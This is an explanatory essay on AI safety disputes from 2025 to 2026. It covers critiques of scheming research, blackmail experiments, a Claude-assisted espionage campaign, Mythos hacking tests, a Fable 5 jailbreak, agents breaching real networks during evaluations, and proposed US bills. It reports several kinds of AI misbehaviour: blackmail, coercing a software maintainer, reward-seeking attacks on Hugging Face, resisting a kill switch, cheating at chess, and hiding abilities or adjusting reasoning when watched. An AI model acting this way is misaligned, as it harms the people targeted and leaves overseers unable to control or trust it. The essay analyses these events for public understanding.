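*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), one of the most detailed responses, was sceptical of research on "scheming", in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals its operators don't want. All twelve authors worked at AISI, a British government body set up largely because of fears about advanced AI, so they had no obvious reason to belittle those fears.

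They compared this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". Researchers collected such moments but did not count how often the apes would produce them by chance. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had high hopes for a chimp named Nim, reviewed recordings of Nim's sessions and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. In one 16-sign "sentence", Nim begged repeatedly for an orange. After Terrace published his results, funders abandoned the field.

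Summerfield and colleagues complain that research on scheming relies too much on anecdotes. In a famous one, from OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, the model tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. Summerfield and colleagues also say that, as far as they could see, none of the main studies they reviewed had gone through formal peer review, and that a small, close-knit group had written most of them.

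Summerfield and colleagues also complain that some studies lack comparisons. In one widely cited study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did. The researchers warned governments that models might hide their abilities, but the result could equally mean that models follow instructions. Another study counted how often models cheated at chess, but its definition of cheating included any unexpected move, which could just be a bad one. Summerfield and colleagues do accept the result for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the position of the pieces in 74% of games. They suggest repeating some experiments with a harmless story. For example, a model told both to finish its task at all costs and to shut down may waver between the two orders, just as it might if given contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend.

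They criticise the blackmail study mainly for its contrived scenario. Anthropic conceded in its supplementary material that the scenario closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal and put the model under strong pressure. They also object to the claim that models were "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions", comparing a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone.

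Engineers learn a lot from artificial tests. Car makers drive cars into concrete walls to find out what fails under stress, even though motorists rarely do this. The explanation that models merely follow instructions also fits the study of wrong answers much better than the blackmail study, because nobody had asked for blackmail. The comparison with an actor is less comforting than it seems, because an actor on stage has a fake gun, while an agent with access to an email account sends real emails. A threat affects the person who receives it in much the same way whether the model had something like an intention or was playing a part.

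So the tests show that models from several companies can produce blackmail without being asked to. They don't show how often this would happen in ordinary work, and Summerfield and colleagues were right that many people read them as if they did. Newspapers often mentioned Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, when reporting findings about scheming. But Summerfield and colleagues wrote that they wanted better methods because they took the danger seriously.

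A follow-up a year later, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), was more careful about some of this. It calls its simulated failures "early warning signs" and states that they are not real incidents. Two of its five authors are from Anthropic and one is from AISI, so AISI's staff have contributed to this kind of research as well as criticising it. The authors warn that they searched for failures and adjusted their scenarios to particular models as they went. A low failure rate for another model may therefore mean only that they didn't find the version of the scenario that would have made it fail.

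They also mention a case outside the laboratory, in which a volunteer who maintained a popular piece of free software rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. This is one anecdote, with all the faults Summerfield and colleagues describe, but it is now harder to argue that a model would only try to coerce someone in a situation researchers had built for that purpose.

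According to Lynch and colleagues, Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. This may be because training has weakened the tendency to blackmail, or because newer models have learned to behave well in scenarios that look like a well-known test, since a model can act differently when it recognises an evaluation. Results from new, unpublished scenarios would be better evidence of progress than another good score on the old ones.

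### A spying campaign and a senator

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude to do 80% to 90% of the work in a large espionage campaign. It believed the Chinese state sponsored the group. According to the company, the hackers targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a few, after persuading Claude that it was carrying out legitimate security tests. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

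Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, responded by calling for tougher regulation of AI. Yann LeCun told him, in effect, that he was being tricked. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reports that LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into supporting rules that would disadvantage open models. David Sacks had made a similar charge a month earlier.

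LeCun's defense of open models was slightly odd here, because the hackers had used a closed one. Anthropic's safeguards had failed, which was embarrassing for a company that promotes itself as careful. However, Anthropic could detect the campaign and ban the accounts because Claude runs on servers it can monitor. Nobody could have done this if the hackers had downloaded an open model and run it themselves. LeCun could reasonably expect lawmakers to draw that conclusion, so he had a reason to dislike the report, but that doesn't show the report was false.

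Security researchers objected, on better grounds, that Anthropic had published almost nothing they could check. Companies that expose a hacking campaign usually release technical traces, such as the internet addresses the attackers used and the fingerprints of their files, so that other organisations can search their own networks for them. Anthropic's report included none. Some researchers also doubted the claim about Claude's share of the work, because the attackers had relied on common hacking tools that already run with little supervision.

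The campaign itself is still fairly plausible despite these objections, but the figure of 80% to 90% is unverified. Only Anthropic has the full record of what people typed and what Claude did, and "share of the work" could mean commands, hours or decisions. The public has to rely on the company's word, as it did with Amodei's 2023 testimony on biology. If Anthropic published the report to achieve regulatory capture, it had little success in Washington. Congress passed no law in response, and Trump moved against the states' AI laws the following month.

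### The model Anthropic wouldn't sell

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. The company wrote that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave about 40 organisations access so they could repair important software before others had similar tools. Twelve of them belonged to Project Glasswing, a partnership that included Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic also published a 244-page system card, its first for a model that customers couldn't buy.

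By that Friday, CNBC was reporting that Federal Reserve chairman Jerome Powell and Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had called the heads of large banks to an emergency meeting about Mythos. Most of what the public then knew about the model came from Anthropic, so the meeting shows that officials took the company's claims seriously but is not independent evidence that the claims were true.

Sceptics suspected that Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos was an advertisement. In the interview *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier argued that many smaller models were just as capable. The forum post *Against credulous AI hype* recommended reading all model releases and their documentation as advertising aimed at customers and investors, which isn't necessarily false but calls for scepticism. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement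 from Anthropic was overblown*, Marcus pointed out that Anthropic had switched off sandboxing, a protection that real attackers would have to get past, in one demonstration. He also thought that openly available models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its recent predecessors.

Newport, a computer scientist, reported in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that Mythos scored 83.1% on a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 66.6% for Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. He called this solid incremental progress. By the same figures, Mythos failed about half as often as its predecessor, on 17% of the problems instead of 33%. It is hard to say which description is fairer without knowing how hard the remaining problems were and whether they resemble real attacks.

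The comparison with smaller models also needs care, because recognising a flaw in a few lines of code already selected by someone else is much easier than finding it in a whole operating system. Defenders of Anthropic complained that one such comparison had given the small models selected pieces of code and had not reported how often the models raised false alarms. They added that the company behind it had a commercial interest in the result.

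Other people who knew the subject thought Anthropic was right to restrict access. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Alex Stamos, an executive at the security company Corridor, called Glasswing "a big deal, and really necessary" in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The journalist who interviewed Stamos disclosed that his own fiancé worked at Anthropic.

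Anthropic probably lost some sales by restricting access, but the sacrifice was limited. It still had 40 prestigious users and got a lot of attention, and two months later it put a successor with extra safeguards on general sale.

### What the British testers found

Anthropic gave AISI access to the model, and AISI ran its own tests. It began with exercises in which a model must break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded at 73% of the expert-level exercises. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

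The harder test was a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimated that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview.

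| | Corporate network attack (32 steps) | AISI's other attack simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 attempts | No completion |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | No completion |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

Ten attempts are too few to rank these models precisely. The 95% interval for a success rate of 3 in 10 runs from about 7% to 65%. If both versions of Mythos were equally good at the corporate attack, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as the one between 3 and 6 successes more than a third of the time. The other simulation is better evidence of improvement, since no model had completed it before. The firmest finding is that by May, two companies' models could complete a kind of attack that no model could finish at the start of the year.

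The simulations left out much of what makes a real attack difficult. Nobody was defending the network, it lacked the defensive software that companies often install, and the model paid no price for setting off an alarm. The testers had also given the model access to the network and told it to attack. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended systems once it had access to the network, and that it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. (The breaches of real organisations that developers disclosed from July 2026 raised that question in a different way.)

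### Why a rival's result matters

When Anthropic announced Mythos, it estimated that other companies would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities. AISI published its first results for GPT-5.5 on April 30, 23 days after the announcement. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that AISI at that stage credited GPT-5.5 with 2 completions in 10 attempts. The model did better than Mythos on a range of the shorter exercises.

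This made the charge of marketing less convincing in one respect. If Anthropic had invented or greatly inflated the danger to sell its own model, a government laboratory would probably not have found nearly the same abilities in a competitor's. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees a broader trend in which hacking skill emerges as a by-product of models getting better at programming and working independently. A developer may therefore build a hacking tool without intending to.

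But the result undermined Anthropic's suggestion that its model was far ahead of others. It also showed that companies had an alternative to keeping such a model from the public. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 with strict safeguards and gave vetted defenders a version with fewer. Regardless of which company had been more honest, the result was bad news for anyone who had counted on having a year to repair their software.

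### Was Mythos ahead of the trend?

Marcus returned to the subject in May in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, after the testing group METR estimated that Mythos could complete software tasks that take people 16 hours. He pointed out that METR's headline estimate requires a model to succeed only half the time, which is a low bar for most work. He also cited a graph by the writer Ramez Naam that placed Mythos close to the existing trend on a broader index of AI ability. As Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Mythos #3*, Naam argued that Mythos was a jump compared with earlier Claude models, but those had been well behind OpenAI's, so much of the jump was Anthropic catching up and moving narrowly ahead. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputed whether the analysis meant much.

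AISI's own measurements look different. It measures hacking tasks by how long they take human experts, and tracks the length of task that the best models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 were both well above even the faster trend. AISI wasn't sure whether this was the start of a new trend, partly because it had only six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos completed all six every time.

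Both findings can be right. Naam's comparison uses an index of general ability and AISI's uses hacking, and a model can be ordinary on average and exceptional in one field. Marcus's argument is a good answer to people who saw Mythos as a leap towards machines that can do everything. It is a weaker answer to a bank worried about its network. His point about reliability is also less reassuring in hacking than in most jobs, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds three times in ten and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is:

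1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

In a real network, early failures might alert somebody, which would lower that figure. AISI's simulation did not account for this. Still, a tool that fails most of the time can be very useful to an attacker even when it is useless to an employer.

A model that fits the existing trend is not necessarily safe. If models were already improving this quickly before Mythos, the critics' claim that it was nothing special implies that similar models will keep arriving.

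### Washington changes its mind again

The Trump administration, which had scrapped Biden's order and mocked safety rules as a gift to incumbents, began to intervene. By early May, the White House had urged Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Axios. On June 2, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security, whose measures include a clearinghouse where government agencies share information about software flaws. Anthropic says it began working with officials on the approach behind the order about two weeks after announcing Mythos.

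The timing suggests that Mythos had more influence on this government than the previous three years of warnings about extinction. A browser's maker can confirm and repair a security flaw, and banks and security agencies already employed people who understood the danger. Critics of regulatory capture will notice that Anthropic was again involved in the discussions. However, one early result was that the White House pressed Anthropic not to give more customers access to its most impressive product, a restriction that a company seeking an advantage would not normally request.

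### Who suspended Claude Fable 5

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model, but three days later neither was available. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5 used the same underlying model with the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied, and anyone could buy it.

The US government caused the suspension, although Anthropic made it wider than the order required. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that on June 12 the government put both models under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* also attributes the suspension to a directive from the Department of Commerce. The government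 lifted the controls on June 30, and customers regained access the next day.

The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, which is a Glasswing partner and a large investor in Anthropic. They had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

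Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was much less serious than it sounded. It gave the same problems to other models and found that many weaker ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is correct, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from cheaper, publicly available models. Anyone with access to those models could repeat the comparison, though they would need the details of Amazon's report to do it properly.

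The government's side is less well documented. According to the website Agentpedia, Sacks claimed that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem, while Anthropic disputed how serious it was and called the process opaque. The same site reports that Trump told Axios on June 19 that he no longer regarded Anthropic as a threat to national security, so relations between the two had been poor before the jailbreak. Officials may have feared that the tool was dangerous, distrusted the company, or both. Anthropic had also been telling some of them for two months that its best models were exceptionally good at hacking, which probably made a report of a jailbreak seem more urgent.

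Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. It also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The new classifier interrupts ordinary customers' harmless programming work more often than the old one did.

It is hard to see why Anthropic would have wanted the suspension, which took its newest product off the market three days after release while competitors continued to sell theirs. Anthropic's later proposals fit the theory of capture somewhat better. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began to draft a common scale for judging jailbreaks. The proposed scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it makes possible, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic also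 called for strong regulation that would apply equally to all frontier model developers.

The Fable 5 jailbreak would have scored low on this scale, at least for what it added to existing tools, so Anthropic had an interest in proposing the scale. But it is right to ask what a jailbreak adds, and biologists ask the same thing when they compare a chatbot with web search. If officials had had an agreed way to answer that question on June 12, they could have checked Amazon's finding against other models before they acted. The scale was still a voluntary draft in June 2026, and whether it favours large companies will depend on who applies it and on what a small developer or the maker of an open model has to do after a bad score.

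## July to November 2026: real incidents, calls to slow down and share sales

Until July 2026, most of the evidence about what models do on their own came from fictional office scenarios and simulated networks. Then developers began to disclose that agents they were testing had broken into real networks.

Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data, disclosed on July 16 that it had been attacked a few days earlier. On July 20 OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own agents, which it had been testing in a cyber evaluation. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and models OpenAI had not released, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. OpenAI published a technical report on August 26, and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own reports the same day. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep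 isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations it had set up wrongly. Some of the breaches happened as early as April. Harmful code from Mythos 5, one of the three models, ran on 15 systems.

In September the evaluation lab Transluce revealed that OpenAI's agents had hacked US and Australian government websites, as the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* reported. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that they also hacked Canadian government systems. In October Anthropic told US officials that its models had affected government websites too.

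The known harm was small compared with what the companies warn about. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* noted in October that no incident had caused mass casualties or billions of dollars in damage. But a person who deliberately did what was done in any of these incidents would probably have committed a crime.

These incidents are better evidence than the spying campaign Anthropic reported in 2025, because only Anthropic had the records of that campaign. This time a victim reported one incident first, and an outside lab, Transluce, exposed the attacks on government sites, so OpenAI can't have invented either story to make its products look powerful. Transluce has worked with the industry, testing systems for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but it still published findings that OpenAI would presumably have preferred to announce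 itself, if at all.

### Disobedient models or careless tests

The incidents can be read as models going beyond their instructions, or as companies telling capable hacking tools to hack and then failing to contain them. The Associated Press leaned towards the second reading, writing that leading companies had failed to police themselves or design safe experiments. Anthropic's description of its own evaluations as misconfigured also supports that reading. A model told to break into a practice network may have no good way of knowing that it has reached a real one.

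That explanation fits the Hugging Face incident less well. METR concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked. OpenAI had asked them to do well on a test, and they sought information about the test instead. Similarly, in 2016 an OpenAI program playing a boat-racing video game collected points without finishing the race, though it acted only within the game.

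The 700 agents that joined the attack were about 58% of those involved, but they were copies of a few models and were exchanging messages, so their decisions weren't independent. This makes the figure weaker evidence of a general tendency than it seems. If one agent proposed the attack and the others followed, the episode may be closer to a single bad decision than to 700 separate ones. That would still be worrying, because developers increasingly run agents in large groups.

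The attack on Hugging Face came close to loss of control. The agents clearly acted against OpenAI's intentions, but the evidence is mixed on whether the company could reliably stop them. OpenAI took about a week after the attack ended to recognise the agents as its own. Tom's Hardware reports that in one case an OpenAI agent didn't respond to a kill switch and someone had to stop it by hand. The manual stop worked, though, and nothing suggests that any agent kept running for long against its developer's wishes.

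Both readings support the worry about severe risk, but they call for different remedies. Isolating tests better would prevent many accidents of the kind Anthropic described, but it would do less to stop a model that looks for a way around whatever safeguards its developer builds. The charge of carelessness is also a reason to have someone outside the companies check their tests.

OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, gave some evidence of how far training can help. In one of the company's internal tests of computer use, 3.4% of Astra's outcomes were misaligned, compared with 18.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. But Tom's Hardware reports that in tests of whether it could evade oversight, Astra began to detect that testers were watching and changed its written explanations to suit them. OpenAI found that Astra still had difficulty hiding its reasoning during complicated tasks, where hiding it would matter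 most.

### A resignation and an essay

Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, resigned in the second week of September with a post on X that called for a pause in AI development. He feared that "superhuman" systems would escape their makers' control. NDTV reported that he left before his shares in the company vested. Leaving then was expensive because a share sale was approaching, so his resignation is much better evidence of sincerity than anything a chief executive said that month.

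His resignation was less spontaneous than it looked. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over similar concerns and now leads a safety advocacy group, told the Associated Press that he had counselled Coxon beforehand. Wilcox (2026), a software engineer writing in the conservative outlet Blaze Media, notes that a communications firm was seeking interviews for Coxon the next day. He uses this to argue that Anthropic has spent years stirring up fear to shape regulation in its favour. But by his own account, the firm had also worked with people associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose president signed the open letter accusing Anthropic of using safety as a brand. The publicity looks like the work of campaigners who want Anthropic to stop and who had good reason to prepare for it.

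Politicians noticed the warnings. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted Congress to "act with urgency". The next day, September 12, Dario Amodei published the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which urged the whole industry to slow down. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure if researchers used the time well. He also feared that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months, a forecast that, unlike most warnings about AI, people can check by September 2027.

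Sam Altman agreed within hours, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis backed the general direction, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, did not join the 2026 call and told President Trump that there had been too much alarmism and that companies could choose their own pace. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train their models, so it probably has a financial interest in avoiding a slowdown.

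Kokotajlo had the opposite objection. He thought the companies' talk was a way to dissipate the political will that had built up. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead CAISI and now works at Transluce, observed that the companies weren't asking the agency for more oversight, although it was equipped to provide it. They wanted to set their own auditing terms and pick their own evaluators. Stosz's objection is more useful because anyone can check it against what the companies proposed, without guessing at their motives.

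### What caution cost and what it earned

Anthropic began selling shares to the public ten weeks after the essay. It priced them at $83 on November 18 and raised $81.3 billion, a record. At that price the company was worth about $1.5 trillion. OpenAI had not yet gone public. Bloomberg reported in late September that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March.

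Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the calls for caution seemed designed to please investors before the share sales and the midterm elections. He argued that a company that looks like the safest bet attracts money and computing deals that smaller competitors then don't get. He called this "a wall or a moat", with safety as the stated reason. His theory is stronger than the usual charge of regulatory capture because the strategy he describes could work without any new law.

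The dates fit this theory, but they also fit a simpler explanation. The essay came after a summer of break-ins and within days of Coxon's resignation, when a company that had warned of such things for years would have looked odd saying nothing. Some of the essay's supporters also had no share sale coming up. Musk's SpaceX, which owns his AI company, had already gone public in June, initially raising $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Google has been public for two decades, though it does have an interest, since it joined the $26 billion private placement that accompanied Anthropic's sale.

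Actions that cost a company money should be better evidence of its concern about safety than essays are. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and again paused training of its most capable models in September. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Shelving the model was probably a real sacrifice, but customers would also have complained about an agent that ignored its limits, so OpenAI might have held it back even if it had cared only about sales.

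Anthropic pushed back its releases and delayed pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by six weeks. The cost can be estimated roughly. Its revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, up 47% on the second, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). Another quarter of such growth would bring it to about $24.9 billion. Suppose, which is surely too strong, that all growth comes from new models and that the delay pushes it back by six of the quarter's 13 weeks:

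revenue with the delay = $24.9 billion × 1.47^(−6/13) ≈ $20.8 billion

On that assumption, the delay costs about $4 billion a quarter for as long as the company stays six weeks behind where it would have been. Anthropic received about $79.4 billion from the share sale. If a reputation for caution raised the price by 5%, it brought in nearly $4 billion of that and added about $70 billion to the company's value, so an expensive delay can still pay for itself. Nobody knows whether caution raised the price at all. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that the chief executive promised on the day of the listing not to "bend to either business or political pressure", and investors might as easily have marked the company down for that.

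The timing is also slight evidence against the view that the six-week delay was staged for investors. Amodei described the delay in his second essay on November 30, eleven days after the shares began trading, when describing it before the sale would have been a better way to impress buyers.

*Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed just above $97 on their first day, up 17%, while American share indexes stood at seven-month lows. The warnings evidently did not frighten investors away, but they don't seem necessary to explain the enthusiasm either. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) gives revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of the year, about thirteen times the $2.5 billion of a year earlier, and many companies growing that fast could sell shares without warning of catastrophe.

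Anthropic's prospectus listed "existential risks to humanity" among its risk factors. The phrase is weak evidence for both critics and defenders, because companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly so that investors can't later complain that they weren't warned.

*Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggested a different financial motive, that Anthropic and OpenAI were spending money so fast that they needed a slowdown. The idea has some merit, because a company that stops training alone falls behind, but if all of them stop together, each saves money and keeps its place. Anthropic's accounts give it only modest support. The company spent nearly $9 billion on infrastructure and computing in the first half of the year, about 55% of its revenue, and roughly $5 billion in the third quarter, about 30%. Those figures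 leave out salaries and other costs, but the financial pressure was falling when Amodei asked for a slowdown. OpenAI may have been in a tighter position.

### Cheaper competitors

The more persistent commercial threat came from open-weight models, many of them Chinese, which customers can run on their own machines. In a September report cited by Tom's Hardware, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, put the best open-weight models just over four months behind the leading closed American models. OpenAI and Anthropic had been warning American officials about Chinese open-weight models since at least July.

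Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, called the timing of the request for a slowdown "very suspicious", but she also believes that the companies are genuinely worried. Max von Thun, who directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly campaign group, thinks many of the safety views are "very genuinely held". He adds that companies without much protection from competitors also have commercial reasons to express those views, and he warns against letting them form "a safety cartel". This account of mixed motives is better than one that treats the warnings as purely sincere or purely commercial. Arguments about sincerity don't settle the question, because von Thun's objection applies even if Amodei means what he says.

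Open models carry their own risk because many versions without safeguards are already available. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology at the University of Staffordshire, said that removing the safeguards gives a model no new abilities and only stops it from refusing requests. Even so, a model that no longer refuses may give a hacker or would-be poisoner enough help.

A voluntary slowdown would not by itself protect the leading companies from these competitors. If the leaders stop for six weeks and open-weight developers don't, a four-month lead shrinks by about a third. Slowing down helps an American company commercially only if it also leads to rules that hold others back, such as limits on open models or on the chips that Chinese developers can buy. OpenAI reportedly supports a bill to tighten the chip limits, and Anthropic has lobbied for them for years. Those requests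 are the strongest support for von Thun's suspicion, although someone who feared an uncontrolled race would want the same limits.

### The bills in Congress

On June 4 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the first serious federal AI bill of the year. LawAI, a think tank that studies AI law, reports that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept federal preemption of state AI laws. Trahan said she was moved to support the bill by the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic, its developer, had warned about. AISI had tested the model by then, so she didn't have to rely on Anthropic alone.

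Roll Call reported that the draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, it allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, where the state laws cap the total at between $1 million and $3 million. A company that broke one rule for a month could owe $30 million. The consumer group Public Citizen still called the draft a disaster that large technology companies were celebrating. The group's counsel, J.B. Branch, objected in Gizmodo's *New bipartisan legislation takes a big step forward in restricting state regulation* that the draft did nothing about discrimination, fraud or deepfakes while taking power from the states that had acted on such harms, a trade that critics had worried about in 2023.

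On July 23 Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues from both parties introduced the part about frontier models as the FRONTIER Act. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* expressed surprise that it had taken only seven weeks. They introduced the bill three days after OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face, but the text came from the June draft, so the attack can't have inspired it.

Other proposals followed in the autumn. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, drafted a bill on catastrophic risks with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Some members of Congress wanted to require kill switches. Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for people who build it. In early December, the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set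 their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on what a final law should contain or whether it should override state laws.

The developers had published their own plans in June. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law included tests for severe risks, outside audits and safety conditions for selling to the government. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that these requirements depend on test methods and other groundwork that don't yet exist. If Congress passed such a law before the groundwork existed, the requirements would look strict but might have little effect for some time. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, said OpenAI's proposals were vague and that the company ultimately wanted to stop states from regulating.

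### What Anthropic asked for

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed that frontier developers test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. Developers would publish the results, hire independent evaluators and report serious incidents within 15 days. The rules would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and are also large businesses, with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion.

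The document is most specific about state law, which it says Congress should override only with a federal law at least as rigorous as the strongest measures in the framework, and even then only narrowly. To prevent "evaluator shopping", in which developers hire the least demanding evaluator, it suggests that the government rate evaluators and sometimes assign them at random.

On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* that it represented the proposals in the June framework. On several points it was weaker than the framework:

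| | Anthropic's framework (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's draft bill (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Standards, and possibly licences | Standards and licences | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Blocking a model | A range of options, from agency orders to lawsuits | The government can halt deployment | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal judge |
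| State laws on frontier models | Override only with a very strong federal law | Override | Override, and stop states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

Under Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill, a judge could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or badly hurting more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. No other federal department or official could suspend a model. The bill would replace state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but leave child safety and civil rights laws alone (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

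The people who fear AI most reacted most angrily to the bill. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which had sponsored California's SB 1047, thought it would leave people less protected than existing law. Hashim (2026) details the basis for that charge in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The judge would owe no deference to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. The bill would require the judge to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of not blocking the model.

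That omission matters a little less than it seems, since the Commerce Department would first have to show that a catastrophe was imminent. But it is still odd to ask a judge who has accepted that to consider the developer's losses. The preemption clause is harder to defend. Eight states were already suing OpenAI, asking a court to stop further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards existed. A law that prevents states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk could end such cases, whatever their merits.

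Critics of the threshold pointed to the Hugging Face attack. Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that such an attack would not trigger anything, because it killed nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage. This is partly wrong. The threshold applies to the harm a model might do, so a judge could act before anyone was hurt. Anthropic also says the draft requires a report whenever a model breaks containment and gets into outside systems. But few judges would conclude from the Hugging Face attack that 50 deaths were imminent, so the power to block would probably have gone unused.

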